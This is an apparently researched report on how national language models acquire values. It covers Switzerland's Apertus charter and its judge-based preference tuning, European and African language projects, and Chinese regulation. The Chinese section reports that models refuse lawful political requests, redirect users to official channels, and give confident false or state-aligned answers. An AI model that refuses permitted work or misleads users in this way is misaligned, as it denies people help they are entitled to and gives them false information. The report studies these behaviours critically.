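### How the charter entered training

The team used the charter mainly to judge answers to contested questions. To find these questions, it had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B score requests in a public collection from 0 to 3 by how much the answer would depend on a person's ideology. A question about the capital of France scores 0, and one about whether parents may withdraw their children from parts of the curriculum scores 3. Qwen's labels matched 73 per cent of 800 human labels. Pairs of human raters, all from the two universities, agreed 66 per cent of the time, so people find the distinction hard too. After adding requests from two other collections, the team had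 72,698 contested requests, about 16 per cent of the total.

Two versions of Meta's Llama and three of Alibaba's Qwen wrote answers to these requests. To get a range of views, the team had them answer as fictional people or as a character based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten more answers to each request. The team then gave Qwen3-32B the whole charter and had it score each answer from 1 to 9. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B gave each. For example, a 60 per cent probability of 7 and a 40 per cent probability of 8 give a score of 7.4. Qwen3-32B also compared the five best answers in pairs.

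Schlag (2026), the project's technical lead, confirms in slides that the team trained Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback". He refers to several judging models, whereas the technical report names only Qwen3-32B.

The scores entered preference tuning through a method called quantile reward policy optimisation. For each answer, the method calculates q, the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher. It then adjusts the model to reduce

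loss = (q − c − b log(π / π₀))²

where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities now and before this stage, as in the Jais formula, and b controls how far the model moves. The constant c depends only on b:

c = b log( b (e^(1/b) − 1) )

With the team's settings, b averages about 0.03, which makes c about 0.89. An answer that does at least as well as eight of the ten has a q of 0.8, which is below c, so training makes it less likely. An answer that does at least as well as all ten has a q of 1, and its loss reaches zero only when it has become about 33 times as likely as before. Training therefore favours only the answers at the very top of Qwen's ranking.

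Swiss researchers wrote the principles, but a Chinese model interpreted them when scoring answers to contested questions, which made up 16 per cent of requests. One of the team's examples of a contested question is how the Russian conflict can end. A reward model that another developer had built from Llama 3.1 scored answers to the other 84 per cent.

The most explicitly Swiss instructions are in the system prompt that the team recommends for chatbots. In it, the team summarizes the charter and instructs the model to emphasize consensus and federalist principles and to use Swiss spelling in German. Anyone who runs the model can delete the prompt.

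### What the team measured

In their account of this stage, Hernández-Cano and colleagues report no comparison of Apertus's answers to contested questions before and after the charter training. They did test the judge by having Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, for example by adding false facts, contradictions or typing errors, and checking whether the scores fell accordingly. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not whether it can distinguish an answer that suits Swiss political values from an equally well-written one that does not.

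The missing comparison would be fairly easy to make, because the team has released the model's parameters from before and after instruction and preference tuning, along with its code and data. A researcher could also repeat the preference tuning with a different charter, or none, and give each resulting model the same survey questions. If the answers hardly differed, the charter would have had little effect beyond that of ordinary training for quality.

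Only the smaller version of Apertus did well for its size on a test of knowledge about Switzerland. The team wrote 9,167 multiple-choice questions on the country's geography, history, social life, politics and insurance. They drew on naturalisation exams and cantonal handbooks, and used GPT-4o to generate some of the questions from official material. The smaller Apertus answered 63.1 per cent correctly, ahead of Llama 3.1 8B (60.0) and Qwen3-8B (60.7). The larger one scored 67.2 per cent, behind Llama 3.3 70B (74.3), Qwen2.5-72B (70.0) and the much smaller Gemma 3 27B (71.0).

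### Whether the charter is specifically Swiss

The main argument for a written charter is that people can read it and object to it. Someone who thinks Apertus is too cautious about political change can point to clause 7.6, on steady steps, and propose a different wording. Users of Sarvam-M have no comparable document, since its Indian character came from prompts and from what the answering models had already learned. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) presents Apertus as an alternative to corporate AI, and public control over a model's values would be a large part of the difference.

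This openness does not extend to the judge's scoring. The charter numbers its clauses so that the judge, Qwen, can base its scores on particular ones, but the scoring prompt tells Qwen to reply with only a number, so nobody can find out which clause lowered an answer's score. An answer could also score well by being clear and polite, whatever it implied about federalism.

Critics could also object that the principles are general enough to fit any assistant. A good test of this is to compare them with the constitution published in 2023 by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. The Swiss team took its method, in which a model chooses between answers according to written principles, from Anthropic's research. Anthropic has since replaced the 2023 list with a longer document. The table paraphrases clauses from both.

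| Swiss AI Charter (2025) | Anthropic's constitution (2023) |
|---|---|
| Be helpful, harmless and honest (1.1) | Prefer answers that present the AI as striving to be helpful, honest and harmless |
| Avoid privileging one culture over another (3.1) | Prefer answers less likely to offend a non-Western audience |
| Avoid harmful stereotypes (4.6) | Prefer answers with fewer stereotypes |
| Give background on medicine and law but no licensed advice (6.2, 6.3) | Discuss medicine and law in general but give no medical or specific legal advice |
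| Claim no human experiences or emotions (11.2) | Prefer answers that do not imply feelings or a human life history |
| Build consensus over winner-take-all outcomes (7.1) | No equivalent |
| Prefer local and decentralised solutions (7.5) | No equivalent |
| Prefer steady steps to abrupt shifts (7.6) | No equivalent |

The objection holds for most of the charter, but not for Article 7. A model that followed it closely might answer a question about school reform differently from Claude, for example by suggesting that each canton try the reform first. Yet Swiss participants considered these principles among the least important.

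Similar wording can lead to different answers, because countries apply the same principle differently. Swiss law has long allowed assisted suicide when the helper has no selfish motive. If a terminally ill person asks Apertus about it, the model should give a warning and refer them to professional help under clause 4.4, but respect their autonomy and avoid paternalism under clause 8.1. The charter has no rule for which clause prevails. A Swiss doctor and an American one might well disagree about that, and during training the Qwen model made the decision.

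Apertus also has users outside Switzerland. Current AI, an international initiative to build a public alternative to commercial AI, runs its first chatbot on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Current AI probably would not have chosen the model for an international service if its answers seemed distinctively Swiss.

Another objection is that a charter records what a country endorses, not how its people disagree. In March 2021, 51.2 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on face coverings in public. Both sides could have accepted every article of the charter. A model that followed the charter would set out both positions without taking sides, so its answers would resemble neither half of the electorate. On KorNAT, a Korean survey test, it would probably score well only when the scoring rewarded neutrality, as Naver's model did.

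Supporters of the charter could reply that an assistant should not simply mirror public opinion, and that a country may want it to behave better than its average citizen. That is a reasonable aim, but it differs from aligning the model's values with a population's. A charter can succeed as a standard of conduct even if the model's opinions don't match those of any particular population.

### Projects that promise languages and open data

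Other European projects say less about values. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model from a consortium of universities and companies led from Lisbon, trained from scratch to cover all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others. The report says that existing open models serve European languages poorly, and it highlights the new model's results in reasoning, following instructions and translation.

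OpenEuroLLM is a separate consortium from EuroLLM. It began in 2025 with European Union funding and set out to train a family of open models for the EU's official languages and those of candidate countries. No well-known study has measured the values of either project's models. Wightman and colleagues compared models with European survey answers, but they covered only commercial models.

Portugal's Amália adapts EuroLLM-9B, a partly Portuguese model, whereas Ukraine chose Google's Gemma as the base for its national model. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe changing the last phase of EuroLLM-9B's pretraining to add 5.8 billion tokens from Portugal's national web archive, roughly 5 per cent of the text in that phase. They excluded Brazilian web addresses because most Portuguese-language text online is Brazilian and models tend to write in Brazilian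 Portuguese.

Much of the assistant training data still came from foreign models. Gemma 3 27B wrote the answers in the team's new Portuguese examples, because the team found it the best open model for European Portuguese. A DeepSeek model produced safety examples in English. A Portuguese linguist prepared 200 examples on grammar, idioms and wordplay. *AMALIA-VL* (2026) describes a similar mixture of translated public datasets and new Portuguese ones for a version that also handles images.

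The training clearly changed how Amália writes. On a test of whether a model keeps to European Portuguese when asked to, Amália scored 95.9 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for EuroLLM-9B and 28.1 for the smaller Apertus. On questions from Portuguese school exams, it scored 68.4 per cent, above EuroLLM-9B's 55.2 but below the 82.8 of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. None of the 17 tests that Simplício and colleagues used compares the model's opinions with those of Portuguese people. A model can use the European Portuguese word for train, "comboio", instead of the Brazilian "trem" and still have the same views as Gemma.

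### Whether better language ability brings closer values

If a model's values moved closer to those of a language's speakers as its command of the language improved, these projects would get closer cultural alignment without having to aim for it. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o).

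Each prompt described a researcher who interviews ten representative citizens about a topic, such as divorce or whether men make better political leaders, and asked for a summary of each interview. No prompt asked for the model's own opinion. The prompts named no country, so their language was the only clue to where the citizens lived. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined citizen as for or against. The tested model's score for a topic is the share in favour, and the combined World Values Survey and European Values Study provides the same share for real respondents. Alignment is the rank correlation between the two sets of shares. It is high if the topics that are popular among the imagined citizens are also popular among the real ones.

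The researchers covered 35 topics with varied wordings and collected 300 responses for each model in each language. After they discarded responses in the wrong language or format, between 111 and 299 remained. They also measured how consistent each model's scores were across repeats of the same topics. Models were less consistent than repeated samples of human respondents, whose consistency ranged from 0.66 to 0.84.

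Inconsistency matters because random variation lowers any correlation. A better model might appear closer to Danish opinion simply because its answers are steadier. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a regression of the form

A = α + β₁C + β₂M + error

where A is the alignment score, C is consistency and M is the model's average on three or four tests of ability in the language. The starting level α can differ for each model, and the regression estimates a separate β₂ for each family of models in each language. A positive β₂ means that more capable models in that family were closer to the opinions of the language's speakers, after allowing for consistency.

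| Language | OpenAI models (β₂) | Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 (p = 0.04) | Positive, significant |
| Portuguese | 0.089 (p = 0.10) | Positive, significant |
| Danish | 0.009 (p = 0.89) | Positive, significant |
| Dutch | −0.19 (p = 0.004) | Positive, significant |

Gemma models with better language ability aligned more closely with local opinion in all four languages, but for OpenAI's models this was true only in English. In Dutch, OpenAI's more capable models were further from local opinion. Consistency had a strong effect throughout (β₁ = 0.62). Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help up to a threshold, beyond which other factors matter more. The smallest Gemma model was weak in every language, so it had the most room to improve.

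These slopes are less certain than the p-values suggest, because each is based on only three models. Repeated runs reduce the noise in each model's score but do not add models. OpenAI's versions also differ in much more than language ability, including how the company tuned them. The imagined interviews, like the percentages that Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked for, partly test a model's knowledge of public opinion.

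Even so, the highest alignment scores were only around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlate at 0.7 to 0.95. The Danish and American publics resemble each other much more than any of these models resembled either public.

A second regression tested whether the models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion:

A = β₀ + β₁U + δ + γU + error

Here U is 1 when the comparison is with the United States and 0 when it is with the countries where the language is native. The baseline β₀ comes from answers generated at random, and δ is how much better a given model does in a given language. The regression estimates γ separately for each model and language, and a positive γ means the model leans towards the United States.

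All six models leaned towards the United States in English, five did in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The lean in Dutch shrank as the Gemma models got larger. The researchers had chosen Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, so the language of the prompt is a strong clue to the culture.

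## Africa: models built on data from language communities

Most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages have so little digital text that developers first have to produce it, whereas European developers could filter text they found on the web. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) compared the sizes of several Wikipedias. Swahili had 59,038 articles for 98 million speakers, and Igbo had 1,487 for 27 million. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none.

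Other web pages add only a little more text. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined three large collections and obtained 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili, 500 million of Hausa, 258 million of Yoruba and 92 million of Tswana. By comparison, the Jais 2 team in Abu Dhabi had 624 billion tokens of Arabic. The shortage affects how well models work. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) found that models did best in Swahili, which had the most text of the African languages compared (2.4 gigabytes), and worst in Wolof, which had the least (5 megabytes).

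Poor tokenisation also makes these languages more expensive to use, because companies usually charge by the token. One school mathematics question in AfroBench begins "Ryan gbin òdòdó 2 ní ojúmọ́", which is Yoruba for "Ryan plants 2 flowers a day". If a model's vocabulary contained all six English words but none of the four Yoruba ones, it would have to spell those four letter by letter. The English would then take 6 tokens and the Yoruba 18, so the Yoruba would cost three times as much. Real vocabularies contain some fragments of Yoruba words, which reduces the difference, although accented letters can add to it by taking more than one token each.

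### Who records, writes and owns the data

Masakhane is an online community of researchers and volunteers who work on African languages. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, according to *Masakhane* (2020). In 2018, only 5 of the 2,695 affiliations listed at the field's five major conferences were African.

Nekoto and colleagues divide the work behind a translation system into roles: writing the original texts, translating them, selecting what goes into the dataset, training the model and judging its output. For African languages, outsiders who could not read the texts had often selected the data. One widely used collection, JW300, consisted of texts created for missionary purposes.

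Masakhane had speakers of the languages fill every role, including deciding what to study, whereas in ordinary crowdsourcing speakers only supply data. It required no qualifications, taught newcomers to train models on a free computing service, and let members vote on the agenda. Within a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. They produced translation systems and test results for over 30 languages, and speakers evaluated the output for about a third of those languages.

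The datasets that followed are much larger and consist mostly of speech. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead African Next Voices, which Meta helped to fund, according to the company's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025). Vukosi Marivate, a Masakhane researcher, is a lead author of *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents the South African part of the project. The part for Bambara, a language of Mali, contains about 423 hours from 512 speakers. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) explains that software trained on 98 hours of human-corrected transcripts transcribed the recordings. The team wanted uniform recordings that would be easy to train on, but acknowledged that a representative collection would include regional accents and people switching between languages.

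Google Research worked with African partners on WAXAL, a speech dataset covering 27 languages (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). In their own languages, 5,021 people described pictures on at least 50 locally relevant topics, producing more than 14,000 hours of speech. Paid local language experts transcribed about 2,340 hours. Five African organisations, including Makerere University and the University of Ghana, led the collection and own the data, while Google provided technical support. One co-author of the paper works for the Gates Foundation.

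Training on WAXAL cut the average word error rate of OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, by 58 per cent. The data is likely to have less effect on a model's values. A model can learn how people talk about markets from someone describing a picture of one, but the speaker will seldom express views on moral questions, such as whether a daughter should obey her father.

### What the models were built from

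The South African company Lelapa AI developed InkubaLM, the African counterpart of the models that Japanese and Korean developers trained from scratch. It is far smaller than those models, with 0.4 billion parameters. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) describes it as pretrained from scratch on Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, isiZulu and isiXhosa.

Nigeria's government backs N-ATLaS. It began working with Awarri, a start-up in Lagos, in September 2024, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025). At the launch a year later, the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, said that N-ATLaS "places Africa's voices and diversity at the foundation of AI", as quoted in Open Source For You's *Nigeria unveils open source N-ATLAS AI model to champion African languages* (2025). The N-ATLaS language model is built on Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters.

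Awarri Technologies' model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, lists about 200,000 training examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and 318,000 in English. Awarri took examples from public datasets and translated them with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, much as Gulf developers did, and people checked the results. It also generated examples from Nigerian news sites. Contributors from all six of Nigeria's regions supplied data through an online platform, but the card does not give their share of the total.

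Uganda's Sunflower relies much more on local sources. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI built two versions, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on Alibaba's Qwen3. The team scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local station, Simba FM. It also collected Bible translations in 28 languages, and proverbs and folklore from community archives. It machine-translated English sentences into languages with little text. The data came to about a billion characters. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work.

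Yu and colleagues built the 2026 AfriqueLLM models by further pretraining Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on 20 African languages. The researchers come mainly from Canadian institutions and Microsoft, so these are not national models. They repeated the smaller text collections up to four times and had GPT-4.1 translate English pages on subjects such as politics, history and food. Other developers concentrate on fewer languages. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents a text collection and a model for South African languages, and *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers one of the languages with the least text.

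### Scores against base models and global models

Adapting a model to African languages can make it worse. The AfroBench benchmark covers 15 kinds of task in 64 languages. AfroLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to five African languages and English, averaged 19.3 out of 100, while the original Llama 3 8B averaged 28.6. AfroLlama scored zero on labelling parts of speech, which suggests it had partly lost the ability to answer in the required form. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 47.7, and GPT-4o averaged 59.6.

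The newer adaptations did better. The N-ATLaS figures come from Hugging Face's *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), an evaluation by outside users on a shorter version of AfroBench. All scores in the table are out of 100, but the tests and measures differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Base → adapted model | Test | Base | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct → N-ATLaS | Seven kinds of task, Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 |
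| Llama 3 8B Instruct → N-ATLaS | The same tasks, Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct → N-ATLaS | The same tasks, Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B → Sunflower-32B | Translation, 31 Ugandan languages | 19.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-32B → Sunflower-32B | School and academic knowledge, three languages | 28.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B → AfriqueLLM | Translation | 52.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B → AfriqueLLM | School and academic knowledge | 48.2 | 48.5 |

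Some of N-ATLaS's gain over Llama 3 is unrelated to Nigerian languages. On reading questions in English, Llama 3 scored 30.8 per cent, little better than guessing among four options, while N-ATLaS scored 68.4 per cent. Llama 3 reads English well, so it probably failed to answer in the expected format, and Awarri's training fixed that. On the same questions in Yoruba, N-ATLaS scored only 35.8 per cent. The evaluators assumed that Awarri had started from the assistant version of Llama 3, because the model card does not list the version.

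AfriqueLLM's gains were mainly in language. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma only on ordinary text in African and other languages, its translation improved greatly but its score on the knowledge questions fell slightly, to 46.7. Adding code, mathematics and the GPT-4.1 translations brought the score back to 48.5.

A small regional team could beat the largest companies at translation. Sunflower-32B translated more accurately than its competitors in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages, and its average score for translation into English was 43.5, compared with 40.8 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35.4 for GPT-4o. Sunflower-32B was far behind GPT-4o on the knowledge questions, where GPT-4o scored 64.8 and InkubaLM scored 24.0, no better than guessing. Cohere Labs' *NILEAGI-SUB*, a later comparison of smaller models on Swahili school questions, ranks an AfriqueLLM model first in two grades and Google's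 Gemma first in the other six.

Most of these tests contain little about Africa. The knowledge and mathematics questions are translations of English tests. For Sunflower's translation test, a language model wrote short texts in English on 20 kinds of situation, and professional translators put them into the 31 languages. A high score shows that a model understands Luganda, but not that it knows how people in Uganda live.

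### Whether local text changes a model's opinions

No published study appears to have compared an African-built model's answers with responses to the World Values Survey or to Afrobarometer, which surveys people across Africa about politics and society. Researchers who study values worldwide have a practical reason not to use Afrobarometer. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), for example, used the World Values Survey because regional surveys do not allow comparisons between continents.

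Awarri asked people to rate its model for "bias/fairness", and the ratings ranged from 1.11 out of 5 in Hausa to 4.01 in Igbo. The model card lists bias as a known problem but does not describe it, so the ratings do not show whose opinions the model expresses.

In a sample conversation on the card, a user asks in Hausa what *gwagwarmaya* means. The word means "struggle", and Hausa speakers often use it for political struggle. N-ATLaS explains it as a way of learning skills through repetition and challenge. It recommends *gwagwarmaya* for building confidence and overcoming fear, in six numbered points with bold headings. The answer is in Hausa but resembles an English self-help article. One answer about vocabulary proves little about the model's views on family or religion, but it shows how a model can write in a language without reflecting its speakers' concerns.

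Text written by local people can probably affect a model's moral judgements in some cases. Ojo and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a Yoruba tweet that called Igbo people brainless. The model first labelled the tweet only abusive. After seeing five labelled examples, it labelled the tweet hate speech, as the human labellers had. But the examples may only have clarified the researchers' definition of hate speech.

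Later stages of training could also remove any views a model takes from local text. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compared open models before and after preference tuning on GlobalOpinionQA. All the models' answers were closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, and closer to Americans' afterwards. The initial closeness to Nigerians may mean little, since models without this tuning may simply give vaguer answers. Still, the shift towards American opinion suggests that using local text in pretraining alone may not preserve local views.

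Sunflower's developers mixed example conversations into the Ugandan text so that the model would not forget Qwen's original instruction tuning. Their own tuning used 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones. The published examples of their preference tuning correct factual errors, such as the title of the king of Buganda, or stop the model from repeating itself endlessly. If someone asks Sunflower whether to defy a parent, the advice it gives in Luganda may therefore still come largely from Qwen.

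### A test that researchers could run now

Nigeria would be a good place to start because it has survey data and a national model, N-ATLaS, with a known base, Llama 3. Researchers could put the same questions to both models and a recent global model in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. *EthosGPT* (2025) lists suitable questions from the World Values Survey, including how important God is in the respondent's life, whether children should learn obedience or independence, and whether greater respect for authority would be good. Researchers should compare the models' answers in each language with those of people who speak it. Most Hausa speakers are Muslim and most Igbo speakers are Christian, so a national average would describe neither group well.

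The main result would be

G = [S(adapted, Nigeria) − S(base, Nigeria)] − [S(adapted, US) − S(base, US)]

where S is the similarity between a model's answers and a public's. The second bracket removes any gain that comes from moving closer to both publics at once. For India's Sarvam-M, which did so, the same calculation with Indian opinion gives −0.01. A clearly positive G for N-ATLaS would mean that its training had moved it towards Nigerian opinion in particular.

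The researchers would first have to check that the models understand the questions, because N-ATLaS read Yoruba so badly. They would also have to vary the order of the answer options, because *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence that correcting for the effect of option order can leave a model's political answers statistically random.

This would show whether N-ATLaS differs from Llama, but not whether local authorship made the difference, because so much of Awarri's data is translated. A second experiment could isolate authorship by training one copy of a base model on Luganda text by Ugandans, such as talk shows and folklore, and another on the same amount of Luganda machine-translated from English. Both copies would then get the same instruction tuning and answer Afrobarometer's questions. If they performed equally well in Luganda but the first copy's answers were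 closer to the views of Luganda speakers, authorship would be the likely cause. The experiment would take little computing, since Sunbird AI's further pretraining of its 14-billion-parameter model took only about six hours on four Nvidia processors.

### The case for community authorship, and its limits

Community authorship is arguably a more promising route to distinct values than the methods used for Sarvam-M or Fanar, which relied largely on translated requests and foreign models' answers. Callers to a Ugandan talk show, by contrast, choose what to argue about, perhaps how brothers should divide their father's land, and give reasons that other Ugandans would recognise. Much of this has never been on the web, so the base model cannot have learned it there. Masakhane's method also lets speakers decide what the data is for and which texts to keep. An effect on values is therefore plausible,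 but nobody has measured one yet.

The most obvious limit is the amount of data. At 150 words a minute, 500 hours of radio contain about 4.5 million words, while a base model such as Qwen3 has already been trained on trillions. Sunflower's gains in translation show that a model can learn a lot about a language from a small amount of text. Its opinions may be harder to change, because the base model's training data already included many arguments about marriage and religion in other languages.

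Funders can also influence which subjects the data covers. A charity or development agency is more likely to pay for a model that can advise farmers than for recordings of people arguing about bride price. Five of the 20 kinds of text in Sunflower's translation test concern medicine, health, nutrition, farming or food security, while one concerns family and none concerns religion. The Ugandan team may well have chosen these subjects itself.

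Some material in community collections isn't originally local. Sunbird AI's collection includes professional translations of 25,000 sentences, as well as the machine-translated ones. Ugandan translators choose the wording of these sentences but not their content. The Bible translations are also foreign in origin, but such a text can be a major source of a society's own moral views. Speakers responding to WAXAL's picture prompts choose their own words, though someone else chose the pictures.

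Masakhane's members are also likely to be younger and better educated than most speakers of their languages, because the group works online and attracts people interested in language technology. They may be excellent judges of translation without having typical views on parental authority.

Most of this data is open, which helps African researchers but also lets foreign companies use it. WAXAL, for example, is free for anyone to download. If talk shows and folklore do change a model's values, Google and Meta can train on similar collections, and their models may then move towards African opinion as much as African models do.

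## China: values set by the state

Chinese regulators set requirements for both a model's training data and its answers, and a company has to meet them before it may offer the model to the public. By contrast, speakers of African languages decide what goes into Masakhane's datasets, and no regulator approves the answers of the models trained on them. China's requirements make its models the best test of whether a national model can differ measurably from foreign ones. Chinese models do differ, mainly on Chinese politics, but there is much less evidence of a difference on family, religion or work.

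A Chinese model can answer a question differently from other models for several reasons. Its developer may have trained it to refuse the question, or may run a filter that blocks the answer. The model may have learned to present the government's position as fact. It may also have learned from text that the state wrote or censored, though an American model can learn from such text too.

### From the law to test questions

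China's government issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in the summer of 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), explain that Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch.

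The numerical targets come from a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. Under it, each company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions about these risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

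The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything political. The model has to give answers to these questions that the assessors will accept, so the developer has a reason to teach it the official position.

By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies. The regulator also checks models after launch. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which, according to the regulator, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Companies that break the rules face penalties under several laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. An amendment in force since January 2026 raised that law's fines.

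### Refusals

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They put each question to nearly all the models in 100 separate conversations. The subjects came from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

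The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, the language of the question should have mattered more. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so their refusals were not simply due to weaker ability or general caution.

It is harder to show that the rules caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the Measures took effect in August 2023. But it has academic origins, which could also explain its lower refusal rate. Apart from DeepSeek, all the Chinese models in the study date from 2023.

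Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more precise method. They wrote 216 requests in which a citizen wants help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Some ask for help organising people, such as running a petition campaign, while others only ask for help expressing an opinion. Half support the government and half oppose it. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place. The versions differ only in the city names and the word for the government.

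The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that the models refused outright. The Chinese models are DeepSeek, Doubao, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American models are GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place | Organising, all settings | Opinion only, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
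| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The requests were otherwise identical, so a general reluctance to discuss politics cannot explain the difference.

The same study does not establish that Chinese models are stricter about politics in general. The researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity and calculated

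D = (C_political − C_other) − (A_political − A_other)

where C and A are the refusal rates of the Chinese and American models. D was 18.4 percentage points, which suggests that the Chinese models are especially strict about politics. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). When the researchers left out two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, D fell to −0.9.

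Counting refusals can also miss other ways of withholding help. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models often deflected requests, for instance by recommending official channels or heavily qualifying their answers. They did this in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English.

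### Official positions in fluent answers

Some Chinese models give fluent but false answers to sensitive questions. One that Pan and Xu tested described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models. Some of these answers may be ordinary errors about obscure people, since a model can invent facts when it has little information.

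Newer models appear to be replacing refusals with answers of this kind. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. They asked the models about 200 images on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and also asked about some of the subjects by name, without a picture. Two American language models separately judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it promoted the government's account, for example by calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". On a sample of 200 answers, the judges agreed with the majority of three human experts 89 per cent of the time.

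Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals fell and the share of answers promoting the official account rose. We would expect this if developers were responding to limits on both refusals and unacceptable answers, but the study did not test the cause. The four models also differ in size, and the latest has a different architecture. Users can recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but they have no such warning when a model confidently gives the official account.

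Asking in Chinese rather than English roughly tripled the odds of an answer that promoted the official account. A model that gave such answers 10 per cent of the time in English would give them about 25 per cent of the time in Chinese. The effect appeared in every model, including the two that were not Chinese, so Chinese regulation of developers cannot fully explain it.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested models for political views without asking for them directly. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with simple requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, each model then read its own description and rated the writer's opinion of the person from very negative to very positive. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire and avoids some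 of the problems with forced choices. However, a model that reads tone differently from the others could score a similar description differently.

Chinese models working in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models working in English did. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. This comparison combines the effects of language and the developer's country, but the researchers also examined the two separately and found differences for each.

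Chinese models also differed clearly from one another. Baidu's model, made mainly for the domestic market, was relatively favourable to figures associated with central planning and with support for China and Russia. Alibaba's Qwen, which developers abroad often adapt, was relatively favourable to figures associated with sustainability, disadvantaged groups, Europe and the United States. Both companies work under the same rules, so their choices about data, training or customers must also matter.

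An older version of the Emirati model Jais was at the conservative and nationalist end of the range, along with a Saudi model, Silma. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was at the progressive end when prompted in French or Spanish. These results are some of the better evidence that national models can have distinctive political leanings, but Buyl and colleagues did not compare the models with public opinion or identify what caused the differences. The claim about "creators" in the paper's title therefore goes further than the evidence.

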